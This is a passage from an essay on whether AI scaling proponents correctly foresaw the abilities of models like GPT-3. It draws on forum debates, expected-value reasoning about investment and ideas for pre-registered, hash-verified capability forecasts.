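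There were good reasons for this view. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a finetuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, so small models might already have had the abilities that seemed new in GPT-3. nost also tested GPT-2 on the order of American presidents. Even when a small model's top prediction was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten. Training rewards a model for improving wherever it is worst, so nost expected each skill to improve gradually and early, with no point at which a model suddenly "gets it".

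A commenter called janus, who identified as one of the enthusiasts, replied that gradual improvement on each step can produce a jump in the success rate on the whole task, as happens on tests that count only perfect answers. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time almost never succeeds. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

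janus added that, in experiments with collaborators, larger models had been dramatically better at solving math problems in several steps, while their accuracy in a single step rose more continuously. Wei and colleagues reported the same pattern at much greater length in January 2022.

janus was closer to the truth about reasoning. Models have since learned to reason through long problems, and a great deal has come of it. In nost's defense, much of this progress came from reinforcement learning and not from larger models alone. nost also suggested that human reasoning needs a critic that can throw out a whole train of thought, which GPT couldn't do because it couldn't take back what it had written. Reasoning models later learned to do something similar by checking their work in writing and starting again.

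Parts of nost's forecast would be hard to refute whatever happened. In the replies, nost expected language models to keep getting better at unreliably imitating abstraction. If a correct proof can count as an imitation of reasoning, no test result can show that the forecast was wrong. A proponent's claim that some larger model will eventually succeed has the same flaw. nost did acknowledge the forecast's limits when publishing the July draft in November, writing that they no longer fully endorsed all of it and that early BIG-bench results showed sudden improvement on two tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

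The post shows that believing in scaling laws was no longer unusual by 2021. A well-informed critic expected the loss to keep falling, as the enthusiasts did, so a correct loss forecast from that year would get a factor close to 1. They disagreed about abilities, and the enthusiasts could have gained a lot by writing down probabilities for those.

### Knowing that scale would pay

A company can have good reason to build a larger model without knowing what it will do. Suppose training the model costs $5 million, and it has 20 possible uses, each worth $10 million if it works. A proponent gives each use a 10 percent chance, so the expected value is $20 million and the model is worth building. An outsider gives each use a 2 percent chance, so the expected value is only $4 million and the outsider decides not to build it.

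Assuming the uses succeed or fail independently, the proponent thinks there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will work. But both people think any particular use probably won't work. The proponent's advantage in investing comes from many small differences in probability, which would barely show up in a list of confident predictions.

GPT-3 fits this description. Barnett gave OpenAI credit for seeing that a large investment in compute could put it about two years ahead. Christiano counted other laboratories' failure to invest in scaling as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though he thought the evidence overall favored his own. Yudkowsky had argued in the chat that technology often advances through "secrets", knowable things that few people have noticed or acted on. Scaling may have been such a secret in 2019.

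Ganguli and colleagues explain how knowing the scaling laws gives developers such an advantage. Developers can calculate the cost of reaching a given loss and compare it with the expected benefit, which makes building a model more like engineering than trial and error. Yet the same researchers were surprised to find, in their own tests, that larger language models did better as simple recommendation systems.

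Spending is the best evidence that proponents knew better than others whether scaling was worth the investment, because a company commits the money before it sees the results. But it shows only that the company expected the benefits to exceed the cost. If OpenAI thought success would be worth $500 million and the model cost $5 million, a 1 percent chance of success would have been enough to cover the cost on average. Companies also have motives besides profit, and Ganguli and colleagues list scientific interest and prestige among them.

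An investor's edge is easier to measure than a forecaster's, because a market price already reflects what other people expect. Yudkowsky told Christiano that a correct prediction about relative stock prices would impress him even if Yudkowsky hadn't bet against it. Christiano's investments show how limited such an edge can be. His heavy bet on AI over the previous year made money, but he had moved his money from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to other semiconductor companies, which rose 50 percent while Nvidia rose 70 percent.

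There was no such price for language model abilities in 2019. Showing that proponents knew more about them would require forecasts of the same ability from both proponents and outsiders. A commenter in the 2021 discussion argued that predicting abilities from scale would be enormously valuable, so if nobody was doing it, it was probably too hard. The commenter added that OpenAI had made a rough prediction of this kind by betting heavily that more scale would bring more capability.

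The lack of published predictions about specific abilities is weaker evidence than it seems that proponents made none, because a company that could predict abilities would have good reason to keep its predictions private.

### What laboratory records could add

Internal records from before GPT-3 could settle some of this. The most useful would be a document from early 2020 that listed abilities, gave each a probability and predicted how many parameters a model would need to acquire it. Requests for computing time might show what the researchers told their managers to expect. The dates of test files could also help. If someone at OpenAI wrote the arithmetic tests before any model could add three-digit numbers, that person had at least considered that a model might learn arithmetic. Tests written after a model had surprised its developers would be evidence against foresight.

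Records of the smaller GPT-3 models' results would also matter. Someone who had seen those models begin to add three-digit numbers had an advantage over the public, but it came from private data, not from a better understanding of scaling. Knowing a company's plans also gives a forecaster an advantage. Christiano said he was trying to ignore what he knew about such plans when he made his olympiad forecast, because a laboratory's choice of problems matters a lot.

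To show this, a company would have to release all of its forecasts, including the ones that were wrong. OpenAI chose which of Sutskever's emails to publish, though even those included some failed forecasts. Amodei said in 2023 that specific abilities were very hard to predict. This suggests that OpenAI's files contain few successful forecasts of them, but he may not have known what every colleague wrote down.

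Few outsiders in 2019 wrote down how likely they thought it was that a language model would learn to add or program, so their expectations can't be compared with those of proponents. Asking them now wouldn't help, because they know what happened. For future models, a company could ask its own staff and a group of outside experts the same questions before training starts. It could keep the answers secret and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the answers that would change if anyone altered them. After releasing the model, the company could publish the answers, and anyone could use the hash to check that they hadn't been changed.
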